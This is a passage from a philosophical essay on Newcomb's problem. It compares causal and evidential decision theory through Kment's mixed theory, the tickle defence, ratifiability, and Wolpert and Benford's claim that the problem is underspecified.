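This doesn't settle which kind of causal belief is relevant. Kment describes a person who can press a button that will make the world better. She is certain that if she doesn't, Mary will soon press another button with the same effect. If the first person presses hers, she causes the improvement, but the world improves either way. Since she doesn't care who causes it, pressing is no better than not pressing. A rule of choosing the act most likely to cause good results wrongly favors pressing, while Gibbard and Harper's formula correctly ranks the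 two options equally. So it is only approximately true that CDT evaluates an act by its effects.

A more technical complaint was also that CDT lacked a representation theorem as good as the one Ethan Bolker had proved for Jeffrey's theory. Bayesians like to support their theories with such theorems, which prove that if an agent's preferences or comparative beliefs obey certain axioms, she can be described as maximising expected utility with some set of credences and utilities. Joyce (1999), in *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory*, calls the lack of a comparable theorem CDT's main foundational shortcoming.

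Two earlier attempts relied on existing theorems. Gibbard used Savage's, adding the conditions that the agent is certain what each act would bring about in each state and certain that the states don't depend on her act. Armendt used a theorem of Peter Fishburn's. Joyce objects that both theorems assume acts that a reasonable agent might regard as impossible. For instance, Fishburn's requires an act that could make someone indifferent between an asteroid destroying all life in five minutes and a thousand years of peace and prosperity.

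Joyce's own theorem begins with two rankings. One compares how likely things are under various suppositions, such as whether X supposing C is more likely than Y supposing D. The other compares how desirable they are. If the rankings satisfy seven axioms, exactly one assignment of probabilities under suppositions represents the first, and an expected utility, unique except for its unit and zero point, represents the second.

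The theorem leaves open what kind of supposition the agent uses. An evidentialist adds a condition that turns probability under a supposition into ordinary conditional probability, while a causalist adds conditions that make it express beliefs about what would happen. Joyce concludes that the two theories agree about what value is but disagree about the point of view from which the agent should assess her acts.

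This is a good answer to the charge that causal beliefs don't fit into a Bayesian framework. However, the causalist still has to assume those beliefs, as constraints on supposition, rather than derive them from anything simpler. It also gives no reason to prefer CDT to EDT, because it supports both.

### Betting on the past and on the laws

Ahmed's example of Alice makes trouble for CDT with the same arithmetic that supports two-boxing. Her two bets are on P, the proposition that the past was such as to cause her to take the second. Kment works through a version in which the agent is certain of determinism. With a credence of q in P, the causal values are:

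First bet: 10q − 1 × (1 − q) = 11q − 1

Second bet: 1 × q − 10 × (1 − q) = 11q − 10

The first bet is $9 ahead at any credence, just as two-boxing is always $1,000 ahead. But Alice is certain to lose the first bet if she takes it. *Causal Decision Theory is false* concludes from a similar case that CDT "stands refuted".

A two-boxer can consistently agree with Ahmed about Alice. In the ordinary Newcomb problem, the predictor may be wrong, and then a two-boxer leaves with $1,001,000. The corresponding prize for Alice is the $10 she would win if she took the first bet and P were true, but she is certain that this cannot happen. However, in the blog post *Fixing the Past and the Laws*, Schwarz questions whether P is outside the agent's causal control, since P implies something about what she will do.

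Schwarz does accept Ahmed's verdict on a second case, which concerns the laws of nature. An agent is confident of a principle L which, if true, is a deterministic law. She must either affirm or deny L, and she cares only about saying something true, so she should obviously affirm it. Suppose L is true and she affirms it. On the usual account of counterfactuals, if she had denied L, the past would have been the same. That past and L together guarantee that she affirms L, so L would have been false and her denial true. Denying L would therefore produce a true statement whenever affirming it would, so Gibbard and Harper's formula never gives denial the lower value, however confident she is of L.

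Lewis had accepted the counterfactual behind this argument. In "Are We Free to Break the Laws?", he says that in a deterministic world where he kept his hand down, some law would not have held if he had raised it. He denies that this gives him the power to break laws. Causalists could instead hold the laws fixed and let the distant past vary slightly, which gives the right answer in both of Ahmed's cases. Kment shows that this approach gives the wrong answer about a different bet on the laws.

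Adam Elga poses a dilemma for causalists in *Confession of a causal decision theorist* (2022). They want to say that an agent should affirm a deterministic theory she is confident of, and that she should always two-box when two-boxing causally dominates. According to Fusco's *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist* (2024), Elga argues that no single way of supposing an act gives both answers when the Newcomb payoffs depend on the same laws. Fusco replies that the agent need not start from the same credences in both problems, because considering a decision can change what she believes about the laws.

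Joyce has proposed a different solution, which Kment reports. If the past and the laws leave only one act possible, the agent isn't really facing a choice, so she should evaluate her acts on the assumption that more than one is possible. Kment tests this with a person who is very confident that determinism is true and can bet for or against it. Betting for it pays $1,000,000 if it is true and nothing if it is false. Betting against it loses $1,000,000 if it is true and wins $1 if it is false. If she sets determinism aside, she bets against it to win $1, which is hard to accept when she is very confident that this bet will lose her $1,000,000.

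### Kment's mixed theory

Kment thinks the mistake is to evaluate acts in situations the agent knows cannot arise. In his theory, the agent holds fixed every fact her decision doesn't affect, including the past and the laws, and evaluates each act on the assumption that those facts allow it. Alice should therefore ignore the chance of winning $10, because P is false given any past that allows her to take the first bet.

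The resulting value is a weighted average of the two older ones:

U(A) = w × (evidential value of A if the unaffected facts determine the choice) + (1 − w) × (causal value of A if they do not)

The weight w is the agent's credence that the unaffected facts determine whether she does A, given that they allow A. She should follow EDT and one-box if she is certain that they determine her choice, and follow CDT and two-box if she is certain that they don't. Kment has to give up the principle that causal dominance always settles a choice, and he argues that Ahmed's bet on the past justifies this.

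For an accuracy of 0.99 and an even credence about the forecast, Kment calculates a value of 990,000 for one-boxing and 11,000 for two-boxing if the agent is certain of determination. If she is certain of its absence, the values are 500,000 and 501,000. Even a very small weight on the first, evidential pair of values reverses the causal ranking. If the same accuracy and credence hold on either assumption, and she thinks both acts equally likely, one-boxing has the higher value once her credence in determination exceeds about 0.2 per cent. Few people could confidently put their credence lower than that, so the theory implies that most people should take one box.

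The main objection is that the theory treats determination and near-determination so differently. If the agent is certain that the unaffected facts give one of her acts a chance of 99 per cent, or 99.9, or even 99.99, two-boxing stays $1,000 ahead. Once she is certain that they determine her act, one-boxing is ahead by $979,000. Kment replies that her credence about the box, on the assumption that a given act is possible, jumps at the same point. If the facts merely make an act likely, both acts are possible, and knowing that one of them is possible reveals nothing about the box. If they determine the act, only the one she performs is possible, so supposing that one-boxing is possible means supposing that she one-boxes. This explains the jump, but nearly a million dollars of expected value still depends on a difference that would be extremely hard to detect in practice.

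## The case that self-knowledge leads evidential reasoners to two boxes

Some evidentialists agree with causalists that the right choice in Newcomb's problem is to take both boxes, but reject the causalist reason for it. On their view, an agent who knows her own mind well enough learns nothing from her choice about what is in the opaque box. EDT's formula then favours taking both boxes, without relying on causal beliefs.

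The argument is easiest to follow in a medical example. In the 1950s, tobacco companies promoted the idea that smoking doesn't cause lung cancer, and that a genetic condition causes both the cancer and a desire to smoke. The statistician Ronald Fisher took a similar hypothesis seriously. The hypothesis was wrong, but philosophers still use the story as an example, often with a lesion in place of the gene. If a person enjoys smoking, dreads cancer and believes the story, should she smoke?

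### The smoking example

Suppose that 20 per cent of people have the lesion. A desire to smoke affects 90 per cent of people with the lesion and 20 per cent of people without it. Of those who feel the desire, 80 per cent smoke, whether or not they have the lesion. Of those who don't feel it, 10 per cent smoke. A group of 1,000 people then looks like this:

| | Smoke | Abstain |
|---|---|---|
| Desire and lesion | 144 | 36 |
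| Desire, no lesion | 128 | 32 |
| Lesion, no desire | 2 | 18 |
| Neither | 64 | 576 |

Of the 338 smokers, 146 have the lesion, or 43 per cent. Of the 662 abstainers, only 54 have it, or 8 per cent. For simplicity, let everyone with the lesion get cancer and nobody else. With the utilities in *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, smoking adds 1 and cancer subtracts 10, so the evidential expected utilities are:

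Smoking: 1 − 0.43 × 10 = −3.3

Abstaining: 0 − 0.08 × 10 = −0.8

EDT seems to tell her to abstain, although abstaining wouldn't protect her. Almost everyone thinks this is bad advice, so the example looks worse for EDT than Newcomb's problem, where people's intuitions differ.

The tickle defence replies that these sums leave out something the agent knows. In the story, the lesion makes people smoke by making them want to, and a person can usually tell whether she wants a cigarette. Suppose she does. She then belongs in the first two rows of the table, where 144 of the 272 smokers and 36 of the 68 abstainers have the lesion. Both fractions are 53 per cent. Her desire is bad news, but acting on it is no further news:

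Smoking: 1 − 0.53 × 10 = −4.3

Abstaining: 0 − 0.53 × 10 = −5.3

EDT now favours smoking by exactly the value of the pleasure. For people without the desire, the probability of the lesion is 3 per cent whether or not they smoke. The desire screens off the act from the lesion, in the sense used for the barometer.

The tickle defence takes its name from a variant of Newcomb's problem in which the agent feels a tickle in her little finger if and only if the opaque box is full. Once she knows whether she feels the tickle, her choice gives her no further evidence about the box. The standard problem includes no such tickle, so the defence needs something else that would make her choice uninformative about the box.

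### Eells's general argument

Ellery Eells argued in 1981 and 1982 that a sophisticated agent always has a substitute, now called a metatickle, which is a proposition describing her own beliefs and desires. He concludes in *Rational Decision and Causality* that EDT gives the same prescriptions as dominance and CDT. If he is right, CDT is superfluous. *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory* (1988) credits him with the most thorough defence of that view.

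His argument starts from the thought that something about the agent, C, must explain both her choice and the forecast. Eells assumes that C can lead a rational person to an act only by giving her beliefs and desires that make the act look best. Let T be the full description of those beliefs and desires, and A the act. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, sets out the steps:

1. Given T, the presence of C makes no difference to the act: P(A given T and C) = P(A given T and not C).
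2. The agent knows T, so her credences already take it into account. For her, P(A given C) = P(A given not C).
3. Probabilistic independence is symmetrical, so P(C given A) = P(C given not A).
4. The forecast is connected with her act only through C. Her act therefore tells her nothing about the forecast either.

Her credence that the opaque box is full is therefore the same whichever act she considers. Each act's evidential value then equals its causal value, and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more than one-boxing.

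The agent must know her own beliefs and desires, and must also believe Eells's account of how C works. Eells also assumes that C doesn't influence her decision rule, or at least that she thinks any such influence is too weak to matter. His reason, which Khan quotes, is that whatever made her rational, such as her training and genetic make-up, will be "overwhelming".

This last assumption is more plausible in the smoking case than in Newcomb's problem. Smokers and abstainers may well want different things. But the participants in Newcomb's problem all want money and all know the same rules, so one-boxers and two-boxers probably differ in how they reason. A competent predictor would want to know whether a participant thinks like Ahmed or like Lewis, and a description of her beliefs and desires may not reveal this.

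One could add the decision rule to T. But an agent who knows her beliefs, desires and rule can work out what she will do, so the other act has probability zero and its evidential expected utility is undefined. Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, shows this in an extreme case. If the predictor is infallible and the agent knows that she will maximise causal expected utility, she must be certain from the start that she will take both boxes and that the opaque box is empty. The two theories can't conflict for her, because only one act has an evidential expected utility. But this agent follows causal decision theory, so the result doesn't show that a follower of EDT would also become certain of taking both boxes.

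### How much self-knowledge is enough

Lewis accepted that the tickle defence works for a fully rational agent, if full rationality includes self-knowledge. He objected that decision theory should also advise partly rational people, who may be unable to tell before they act how strong their desires are.

Small gaps in self-knowledge can matter. Suppose the smoker's impression of whether she has the desire is right 90 per cent of the time, and the impression doesn't affect what she does. If she seems to feel the desire, her probability of having the lesion is 52 per cent given that she smokes and 28 per cent given that she abstains, and EDT still recommends abstaining. If her impressions are right 99 per cent of the time, the figures are 53 and 49 per cent, and EDT recommends smoking.

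The screening doesn't have to be perfect. The gap between the two probabilities only has to fall below 0.1 for the smoker, but it must fall below 0.001 in Newcomb's problem. The tickle defence is therefore hard to apply there, because even a slight remaining correlation favours one box.

In *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, Huttegger (2023) replies to Lewis that the aim is to compare the best versions of the two theories. He adds that CDT is demanding too, because an agent who can't identify her own desires might also struggle to assign credences to every relevant dependency hypothesis. This reply is reasonable, but it assumes that the best version of EDT is for an agent who knows herself.

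Schwarz rejects that assumption in the blog post *Realistic Newcomb Problems*, which discusses Ahmed's treatment of such cases. He argues that decision theory requires an agent to choose what is best by her actual beliefs and desires, and that she can do this without knowing what they are. In his revised smoking case, everyone with the gene wants to smoke so strongly that they would rather smoke and get cancer than avoid both. Everyone else has at most a weak desire to smoke. The agent lacks the gene and slightly prefers smoking, but she doesn't know how strong her desire is. Since everyone with the gene smokes, abstaining would be excellent news, because it would show that she lacks the gene. EDT therefore recommends abstaining. Nobody needs to act irrationally for the case to work, even by EDT's standards. Schwarz isn't completely sure that the case is coherent, but if it is, EDT can give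 a rational agent what most people consider bad advice.

Ahmed endorses the tickle defence for medical cases, and he has an argument that needs less self-knowledge. Suppose the agent knows that smoking is worse news than abstaining, and that if she abstains, it will be for this reason. She would then learn from abstaining only that she responds to news value, which has nothing to do with the gene. So smoking would not be worse news, which contradicts the assumption. Schwarz replies that his agent doesn't know whether smoking is bad news, because she doesn't know what she wants.

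Even if Ahmed's argument succeeds for the smoker, it doesn't carry over to Newcomb's problem. A person who takes one box because it is good news learns that she responds to news value, which is what a predictor would try to find out. So Ahmed can consistently advise the smoker to smoke and still take one box himself. It is easier to use the tickle defence to defend EDT in the medical cases than to show that evidentialists should take two boxes.

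### When the predictor knows more than the agent

Huttegger concedes that self-knowledge may not stop an evidential reasoner from taking one box if she believes the predictor knows more about how she decides than she does. Her beliefs and desires then don't capture everything that her choice reveals. He thinks this puts her in a peculiar position, because she doesn't see herself as acting with "integrity", his term for choosing purely on the basis of her credences, her utilities and a decision rule she endorses. She also has to watch her own choice partly as an outside observer would.

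That is uncomfortable, but Huttegger agrees that it needn't be irrational. People often think that friends can predict them better than they can predict themselves. Neal builds something like this into the definition of the problem by requiring that nothing the participant knows, including how her deliberation is going, should change the probability that the forecast is right given her act. A metatickle that screened off the forecast would violate this condition, so on Neal's definition the agent Eells describes doesn't face Newcomb's problem. Whether a participant could rationally believe that the condition holds is a further question.

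### Learning about oneself by deliberating

An agent may not know her own mind at first, but perhaps she can come to know it by thinking. Jeffrey models this with an urn that contains an unknown proportion of tickets marked "1" and "2". The agent's choice and the forecast are independent draws from the urn, which stands for whatever about her influences both. At first she considers every proportion equally likely. A draw of "1" is then evidence that there are many such tickets, so the forecast matches her choice with probability two-thirds. EDT therefore favours one-boxing, which has an expected value of about 667,000, against 334,000 for two-boxing.

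As the agent deliberates, she becomes more confident that nearly all the tickets bear the same number, so her own draw gives her less evidence about the urn. In Jeffrey's model, when she is about 99.9 per cent sure which act she will choose, a full box is only 0.001 more probable given one-boxing than given two-boxing. Once she is more certain than that, EDT favours two-boxing, even if she expects to one-box.

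Huttegger reconstructs a difficulty that Skyrms saw in this kind of reasoning. Suppose the agent becomes more confident that she will perform an act whenever it has the higher evidential value, and suppose the correlation disappears only as she approaches certainty. If she starts undecided in the urn example, she becomes steadily more confident that she will take one box. When her confidence reaches 99.9 per cent, the two acts have equal evidential value. If she became any surer of one-boxing, two-boxing would look better and her confidence would fall back. So she stays there, almost certain to take one box but, as Skyrms put it, "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts". She reaches two-boxing only if she is already almost certain of it when she begins.

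Eells replied in 1984 that an agent also feels some urgency to act, which can end her indecision and lead her to take both boxes. Huttegger objects that being hasty or slow is not part of her beliefs and desires, so appealing to urgency adds something to EDT instead of applying it. It is also unclear why urgency should lead her to take two boxes rather than one.

Huttegger's solution is to separate self-examination from certainty about the act. When the two acts tie, the agent still has something to learn, because her choice is correlated with the forecast. If she goes on examining herself, the correlation keeps shrinking and two-boxing moves ahead. She may lean towards one box at first, but she always ends up choosing two, provided that the correlation eventually disappears and doesn't return. To handle acts with probability zero, Huttegger extends the conditional probabilities continuously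 from cases where both acts are still possible.

This improves on Skyrms's model, where thinking stops just because two numbers are equal. But Huttegger assumes that enough reflection will remove the correlation, which someone who believes in a better-informed predictor denies. Schwarz raises a related worry about Ahmed's suggestion that a smoker could learn about her desire by deciding. While she is undecided, smoking is still bad news, and once she is certain to smoke, abstaining no longer has an evidential value. Khan shows that Huttegger's method does not reliably reconcile the theories in unstable problems, where leaning towards one act makes the other look better.

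### Ratifiability

Jeffrey proposed that the agent judge her options from the position she would be in after deciding. An act is ratifiable if, supposing she has finally decided on it, no other act has a higher expected utility. He summed up the advice as "Choose for the person you expect to be when you have chosen" (quoted in Sobel 1986, *Metatickles and Ratificationism*).

To apply this to Newcomb's problem, separate the decision from the movement of the hand that carries it out. Suppose the decision is what correlates with the forecast, with an accuracy of 0.9, and that once the decision is known, the movement provides no more evidence. The values are:

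| Supposed decision | Value of taking one box | Value of taking both |
|---|---|---|
| To take one box | 900,000 | 901,000 |
| To take both boxes | 100,000 | 101,000 |

Two-boxing is the only ratifiable choice. An agent who supposes that she has decided on one box finds that she would do better to take both, whereas if she supposes that she has decided on both, she has no reason to change.

The figures in the table hold only if the agent's movement gives no further evidence about the prediction once her decision is known. Bas van Fraassen, a philosopher of science, found a case where the movement does give further evidence. A Newcomb version would have a predictor who foresees slips as well as decisions. If the agent decides to take both boxes but something makes her take only one, the predictor has probably foreseen this and filled the opaque box. So even if she has decided on both, taking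 one box is worth 900,000 and taking both is worth 101,000. The same figures hold if she has decided on one. One-boxing is therefore the only ratifiable act in this version, although a causalist's reasons for two-boxing are unchanged.

Van Fraassen's example concerned two prisoners who must each decide whether to confess. Whatever the other does, each serves less time by confessing, but both do better if neither confesses than if both do. If the influences that might stop one from carrying out a decision to confess would probably stop the other too, confessing isn't ratifiable. Jeffrey still thought each should confess. He had defended ratifiability in 1981, but by the time he finished the second edition of *The Logic of Decision* in 1983, he accepted that it didn't always give the right answer.

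Sobel finds the example far-fetched. A change of mind doesn't count as a slip, so the influence would have to be something like a stroke or a truth drug, and it is hard to see why that would affect both prisoners or neither. Ahmed answers slips differently, using a smoking case where the gene affects whether an intention to smoke succeeds. He takes the agent's real options to be trying to smoke and not trying. Trying is no evidence of the gene, so EDT recommends it. Schwarz agrees. The reply helps the tickle defence, but it doesn't rescue Jeffrey's definition, which evaluates the act performed after a decision.

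In Sobel's own counterexample, a man in a cinema would love some popcorn but is nearly sure that it has sold out. He believes that a message flashes on the screen, too quickly for him to notice, if and only if there is popcorn. He also believes that he is so suggestible that he will go to buy some if and only if the message flashes. Going would therefore be strong evidence that there is popcorn, so under EDT he should go. As he becomes surer that he will go, he becomes surer that there is popcorn. By the end, his choice may give him no new evidence, and EDT and CDT may agree, but only because his own deliberation has led him to expect popcorn. Going is also ratifiable, while staying isn't, since getting up after a firm decision to stay would suggest that the message had flashed.

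This case shows that removing the correlation does not guarantee a sensible choice. That matters less in Newcomb's problem, where two-boxing yields $1,000 more whatever the agent has come to believe about the box. Eells's argument is therefore most likely to succeed where the causalist's choice is also the dominant one, and it doesn't make CDT superfluous in general.

Both ratifiability and CDT evaluate the alternatives with the probabilities of the states held fixed. Skyrms's definition makes this explicit and requires the agent to judge causally which states her acts can't influence. Joyce (2007), in *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?*, argues that valid arguments from ratifiability tacitly presuppose CDT. If so, an evidentialist who adopts ratifiability to take both boxes gives up the advantage of not relying on causal judgments.

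### Jeffrey's doubt about the problem itself

Jeffrey later rejected the question. In *Decision*, and again in his last book, *Subjective Probability* (2004), he compared Newcomb problems to M. C. Escher's staircase, whose steps make sense individually but not as a whole, because they climb continuously and return to their starting point.

One of his complaints is that the story gives the agent too much information. If the earlier agent, whose predictor has an accuracy of 0.9, also knows that forecasts of one-boxing turn out right 69 per cent of the time, she can calculate that her odds of one-boxing are 1 to 4. Her act credence is then fixed before she starts to deliberate. But the standard problem gives only the predictor's accuracy, which is all EDT requires, so this complaint applies only to versions that specify both figures.

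His deeper complaint is about what the agent can regard as an option. In his version of Fisher's story, a smoker's genes give her either a 90 per cent or a 50 per cent chance of continuing to smoke. Jeffrey thinks she is trying to discover how her mind is already made up, rather than choosing whether to quit. In Newcomb's problem, however, the agent can plainly take one box or both. Jeffrey finds it hard to see how she could have that freedom if some hidden state had already fixed the odds of each choice.

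Joyce replies that a deliberating agent is free to believe what she wants about her own acts, because making up her mind gives her new evidence about what she will do, and this evidence can outweigh the earlier correlations. Jeffrey's doubt is also less convincing when the predictor is only slightly better than chance. EDT and CDT disagree even at 51 per cent accuracy, and few people would say that someone whose choices can be predicted only that accurately has nothing left to decide.

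## The case that the problem is underspecified

Jeffrey doubted whether the agent in Newcomb's problem faces a real decision. Levi had already made the simpler objection, in *Newcomb's many problems* (1978, first published in 1975), that the problem is missing a number. If the agent knows only that the predictor is usually right, she can't work out how likely each forecast is given each choice.

The original wording of the problem doesn't supply the probabilities that EDT needs. *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (Nozick 1969) describes a being that has often predicted the agent's choices, has never been wrong about them as far as she knows, and has often been right about other people. The agent concludes that its forecast of her present choice is "almost certainly" right. This gives her the probability that her choice and the forecast will match, but EDT needs the probability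 that the opaque box is full, first given one-boxing and then given two-boxing.

The difference is large when nearly everyone chooses the same way. Suppose that 1,000 people have taken part, of whom 990 took both boxes and 10 took one. Here are two predictors that each made 990 correct forecasts:

| Predictor | One-boxers with a full box | Two-boxers with a full box | Evidential value of one-boxing | Evidential value of two-boxing |
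|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts two-boxing for everyone | 0 of 10 | 0 of 990 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Spots every one-boxer, but mistakes 10 two-boxers for one-boxers | 10 of 10 | 10 of 990 | 1,000,000 | about 11,100 |

Both predictors are right 99 per cent of the time, but one of them uses no information about the person choosing. Even a follower of evidential decision theory (EDT) should take both boxes when facing that predictor.

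More generally, if c is the agent's credence that she will one-box, then

P(match) = c × (accuracy for one-boxers) + (1 − c) × (accuracy for two-boxers)

If c is 0.01 or less, a match probability of 0.99 is compatible with any accuracy for one-boxers, from 0 to 1.

Knowing that both kinds of forecast usually come true is not enough either. Suppose a predictor forecasts one-boxing for only 100 of ten million participants, and is right about 99 of those 100 and about 99 per cent of the rest. It wrongly expects 99,999 people to two-box, and they take one box and find it empty. Only 99 of the 100,098 one-boxers get the million, so one-boxing has an evidential value of about $989, against just over $1,000 for two-boxing.

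Stating the accuracy for each choice separately, as most later writers do, repairs this fault.

Some critics think that no such repair can succeed. Maitzen and Wilson (2003), in *Newcomb's Hidden Regress*, side with the "no-boxers", who hold that the problem has no solution because either too little or too much determines the answer. They argue that the predictor can't have forecast how many boxes the agent will take when she is unaware of any forecast, since she would then have no reason to leave the $1,000. It must have forecast how many she will take when she believes that it has forecast how many she will take. But the forecast she believes in has to be specified in the same way, and so on without end. They conclude that nobody understands the problem.

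They find a similar regress in the probabilities. A rational agent will give one-boxing a probability of zero unless she already accepts that the box is probably full if she one-boxes. But that conditional probability is defined only if she gives one-boxing a probability above zero.

This seems too strong. If a friend says "I've written down how you'll answer this question", most people understand what the friend has predicted without spelling out any beliefs about beliefs. Maitzen and Wilson accept that a similar argument makes the one-shot prisoner's dilemma incomprehensible, and many readers will take that as a reason to distrust the argument.

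### Two games in one story

A more influential version of the complaint is that the story can be completed in two incompatible ways. Wolpert and Benford argue for this using Bayes nets in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?* (2010; revised version in *Synthese*, 2013). Benford, a physicist, had worked with Newcomb and often discussed the puzzle with him. Newcomb asked "why fight a God-like being?" and said he would take only the opaque box.

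Wolpert and Benford describe two reasoners, Fearful and Realist. Both think of the agent as setting a probability of one-boxing, anywhere from 0 to 1, but they disagree about which probabilities the predictor sets.

| | Fearful's game | Realist's game |
|---|---|---|
| The agent sets | P(choice) | P(choice), the same whatever the forecast |
| The predictor sets | P(forecast given choice) | P(forecast) |
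| Joint probability | P(choice) × P(forecast given choice) | P(forecast) × P(choice) |
| Best choice | One box | Both boxes |

Fearful takes the predictor's skill as given. Whatever the agent does, the forecast will match it with a certain probability, and she can't change that. If the accuracy is 0.9 and she one-boxes with probability c, her expected payoff in dollars is

900,000c + 101,000(1 − c)

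This is highest when c = 1, so she should be certain to take one box.

Realist starts from the fact that the forecast is already made and the agent doesn't know what it is. He infers that she can choose with whatever probabilities she likes, and that these will be the same whether the predictor forecast one-boxing or two-boxing. Let q be the probability of a one-boxing forecast, which only the predictor can set. Her expected payoff is now

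1,000,000q + 1,000(1 − c)

This is highest when c = 0, whatever q is, so she should be certain to take both boxes.

In the Bayes net terms used earlier, Fearful draws an arrow from choice to forecast. Realist starts with an arrow from forecast to choice, but he can delete it because he thinks the choice doesn't vary with the forecast. That leaves two unconnected nodes, which means that choice and forecast are probabilistically independent in his graph.

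On this analysis, Nozick's two principles, dominance and expected utility, don't conflict. Realist and Fearful both maximise expected utility, but in different games. Realist appears to rely on dominance because the dominant act in his game also maximises expected utility. In Fearful's game, the probabilities of the forecasts change with his choice, so Wolpert and Benford hold that dominance doesn't support two-boxing there.

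### Why nobody can play both games

The paradox would return if an agent could play both games at once, facing an accurate predictor while choosing independently of its forecast. Wolpert and Benford prove that she can't, except in a trivial case. Let a be the accuracy, with a greater than one half, and let c again be the probability that she one-boxes. The joint distribution must then be:

| | Forecast: one-boxing | Forecast: two-boxing |
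|---|---|---|
| Choice: one-boxing | ac | (1 − a)c |
| Choice: two-boxing | (1 − a)(1 − c) | a(1 − c) |

If choice and forecast are independent, the odds of one-boxing are the same in both columns. This means that the two diagonals have equal products:

a² × c(1 − c) = (1 − a)² × c(1 − c)

If c is neither 0 nor 1, we can divide both sides by c(1 − c). That leaves a² = (1 − a)², which holds only if a is one half. Since a is greater than one half, c must be 0 or 1. So the choice can be independent of an accurate forecast only if the agent is certain to make one particular choice.

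For example, suppose that the accuracy is 0.9 and that the agent has a 60 per cent chance of two-boxing:

| | Forecast: one-boxing | Forecast: two-boxing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice: one-boxing | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.40 |
| Choice: two-boxing | 0.06 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| Total | 0.42 | 0.58 | 1.00 |

She two-boxes with probability 0.54/0.58, or 93 per cent, when the predictor has forecast two-boxing, and 0.06/0.42, or 14 per cent, when it has forecast one-boxing. Realist thinks she can make both figures 60 per cent. But if she did, and the probabilities of the forecasts stayed the same, the predictor would be right about 42 per cent of one-boxers and 58 per cent of two-boxers, rather than 90 per cent of each.

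If the forecast doesn't vary with the choice, the predictor's accuracy for one-boxers and its accuracy for two-boxers must add up to 1, so they can't both be high. Realist's agent could therefore spoil the predictor's record simply by choosing as she pleased. Wolpert and Benford emphasize this consequence because the predictor's skill was supposed to be outside her control.

The trivial case, where the agent can only be certain to one-box or certain to two-box, doesn't help Realist either. With an accuracy of 0.9, the probability of a one-boxing forecast is 0.9 if she is certain to one-box and 0.1 if she is certain to two-box. Her strategy therefore fixes the probability of the forecast, which Realist thought only the predictor could set. She also does better by being certain to one-box, as Fearful recommends.

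A longer version of *What does Newcomb's Paradox Teach us?* (2018) considers whether a third game could capture the story better, and looks at three ways of merging the two games. It uses an extension of game theory in which each player's strategy is a set of joint distributions. In an ordinary game, such as two people each deciding whether to show heads or tails, any pair of strategies has exactly one joint distribution in common, and Wolpert and Benford call such a game "proper". If some pair of strategies has no joint distribution in common, the players can't be choosing independently, and the game is "over-played".

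- Both players have all their strategies from both games. This is over-played, because with a perfect predictor the agent's strategy would dictate the probability of the forecast, which the predictor is also supposed to set.
- The agent has Fearful's strategies and the predictor has Realist's. This is a proper game, but it is just Realist's game again.
- The agent has Realist's strategies and the predictor has Fearful's. This is the combination in the proof, and it is over-played.

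So merging the games never produces a new game that an agent could play. Wolpert and Benford conclude that Newcomb's question is "not properly posed" until someone specifies which game the agent is in, and that it then has a unique correct answer. In the *Synthese* version, they express this as a claim about Bayesian decision theory, which determines the best choice once it is given a single set of conditional independencies. For Newcomb's problem, that means specifying whether the choice and the forecast are independent.

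### Accuracy, prizes and the order of events

Wolpert and Benford call the assumption of perfect prediction a red herring because the two games are incompatible at any accuracy above one half. Jeffrey had already called great reliability a red herring, but for a different reason. Accuracy can still affect what the agent should do within a game. In Fearful's game, the agent should one-box only if the predictor's accuracy exceeds the evidential break-even point.

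The prizes don't appear in the proof either, so changing them won't make the games compatible, but it does change how much each game is worth. In a variant that Wolpert and Benford mention, the agent first picks which game to play. Fearful's game, with a perfect predictor, is worth $1,000,000 to her. Realist's is worth 1,000,000q + 1,000 dollars, where q is the probability that the predictor filled the box. She should pick Realist's game only if q is above 0.999.

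Because time doesn't appear in the proof, Wolpert and Benford infer that the problem would be the same if the predictor made its forecast after the choice, using evidence collected later or even by watching the agent choose. They think this reversed version makes the two sets of assumptions easier to see. Fearful worries that the predictor can observe his choice, while Realist is confident that he can hide it completely, leaving the predictor to guess. A choice obviously can't be both visible and hidden. Lewis allows a later forecast only if something else stops the choice from influencing it. Wolpert and Benford drop this condition, which a causalist would regard as essential.

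They also claim to need only probability theory and the usual axioms of utility, not an account of free will or causation. If they are right, one-boxers and two-boxers are giving correct answers to different questions, and the long dispute over which kind of independence matters is unnecessary. This would also explain why Nozick's friends and students all found their own answer obvious.

### Li and Zenker's derivation

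Li and Zenker (2021) build on this analysis in *Newcomb's problem isn't a choice dilemma*, but describe the missing information differently. They say the original story lacks the causal information needed to settle on a single probability structure. They think earlier attempts to dissolve the dilemma fail, including those that exclude the problem from rational choice theory, restrict the two principles or allow backwards causation.

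Their argument that the two sides make incompatible assumptions goes as follows:

1. Both factorisations describe the same joint distribution, so P(choice) × P(forecast given choice) = P(forecast) × P(choice given forecast).
2. It follows that P(forecast given choice) = P(forecast) if and only if P(choice given forecast) = P(choice).
3. A two-boxer takes the choice to be independent of the forecast, so P(choice given forecast) = P(choice).
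4. A one-boxer takes the forecast to be very accurate, so P(forecast given choice) is not equal to P(forecast).
5. Steps 2 and 4 imply that P(choice given forecast) is not equal to P(choice), which contradicts step 3.

Taking one box maximises expected utility under the one-boxer's assumptions, whereas taking both boxes is dominant and also maximises expected utility under the two-boxer's. An agent who makes both sets of assumptions at once therefore can't expect a single rational choice.

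Li and Zenker present their paper as adding details and "a crucial correction" to Wolpert and Benford's formal proof. Their derivation is more general because it doesn't assume that the predictor is equally accurate for both choices. But step 4 needs the qualification, explicit in the earlier proof, that the contradiction arises only if the agent gives each choice some probability. If she is certain to one-box and the accuracy is 0.9, the probability of a one-boxing forecast is 0.9 both before and after she conditions on her choice. Step 3 is more controversial, since most two-boxers claim only that the choice is causally independent of the forecast.

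### What the agent holds fixed

The case for underspecification is strongest if we ask what stays the same when the agent changes her mind. The earlier agent thinks she is 20 per cent likely to one-box, so with a predictor accuracy of 0.9, she gives a one-boxing forecast a probability of 0.26.

Now suppose she considers becoming certain to one-box. If the predictor's accuracy stays at 0.9, the probability of a one-boxing forecast rises from 0.26 to 0.9. If that probability stays at 0.26, the predictor's accuracy for one-boxers falls to 0.26. The first assumption favours one-boxing and the second favours two-boxing, just as the two ways of drawing the columns in Savage's kind of table did.

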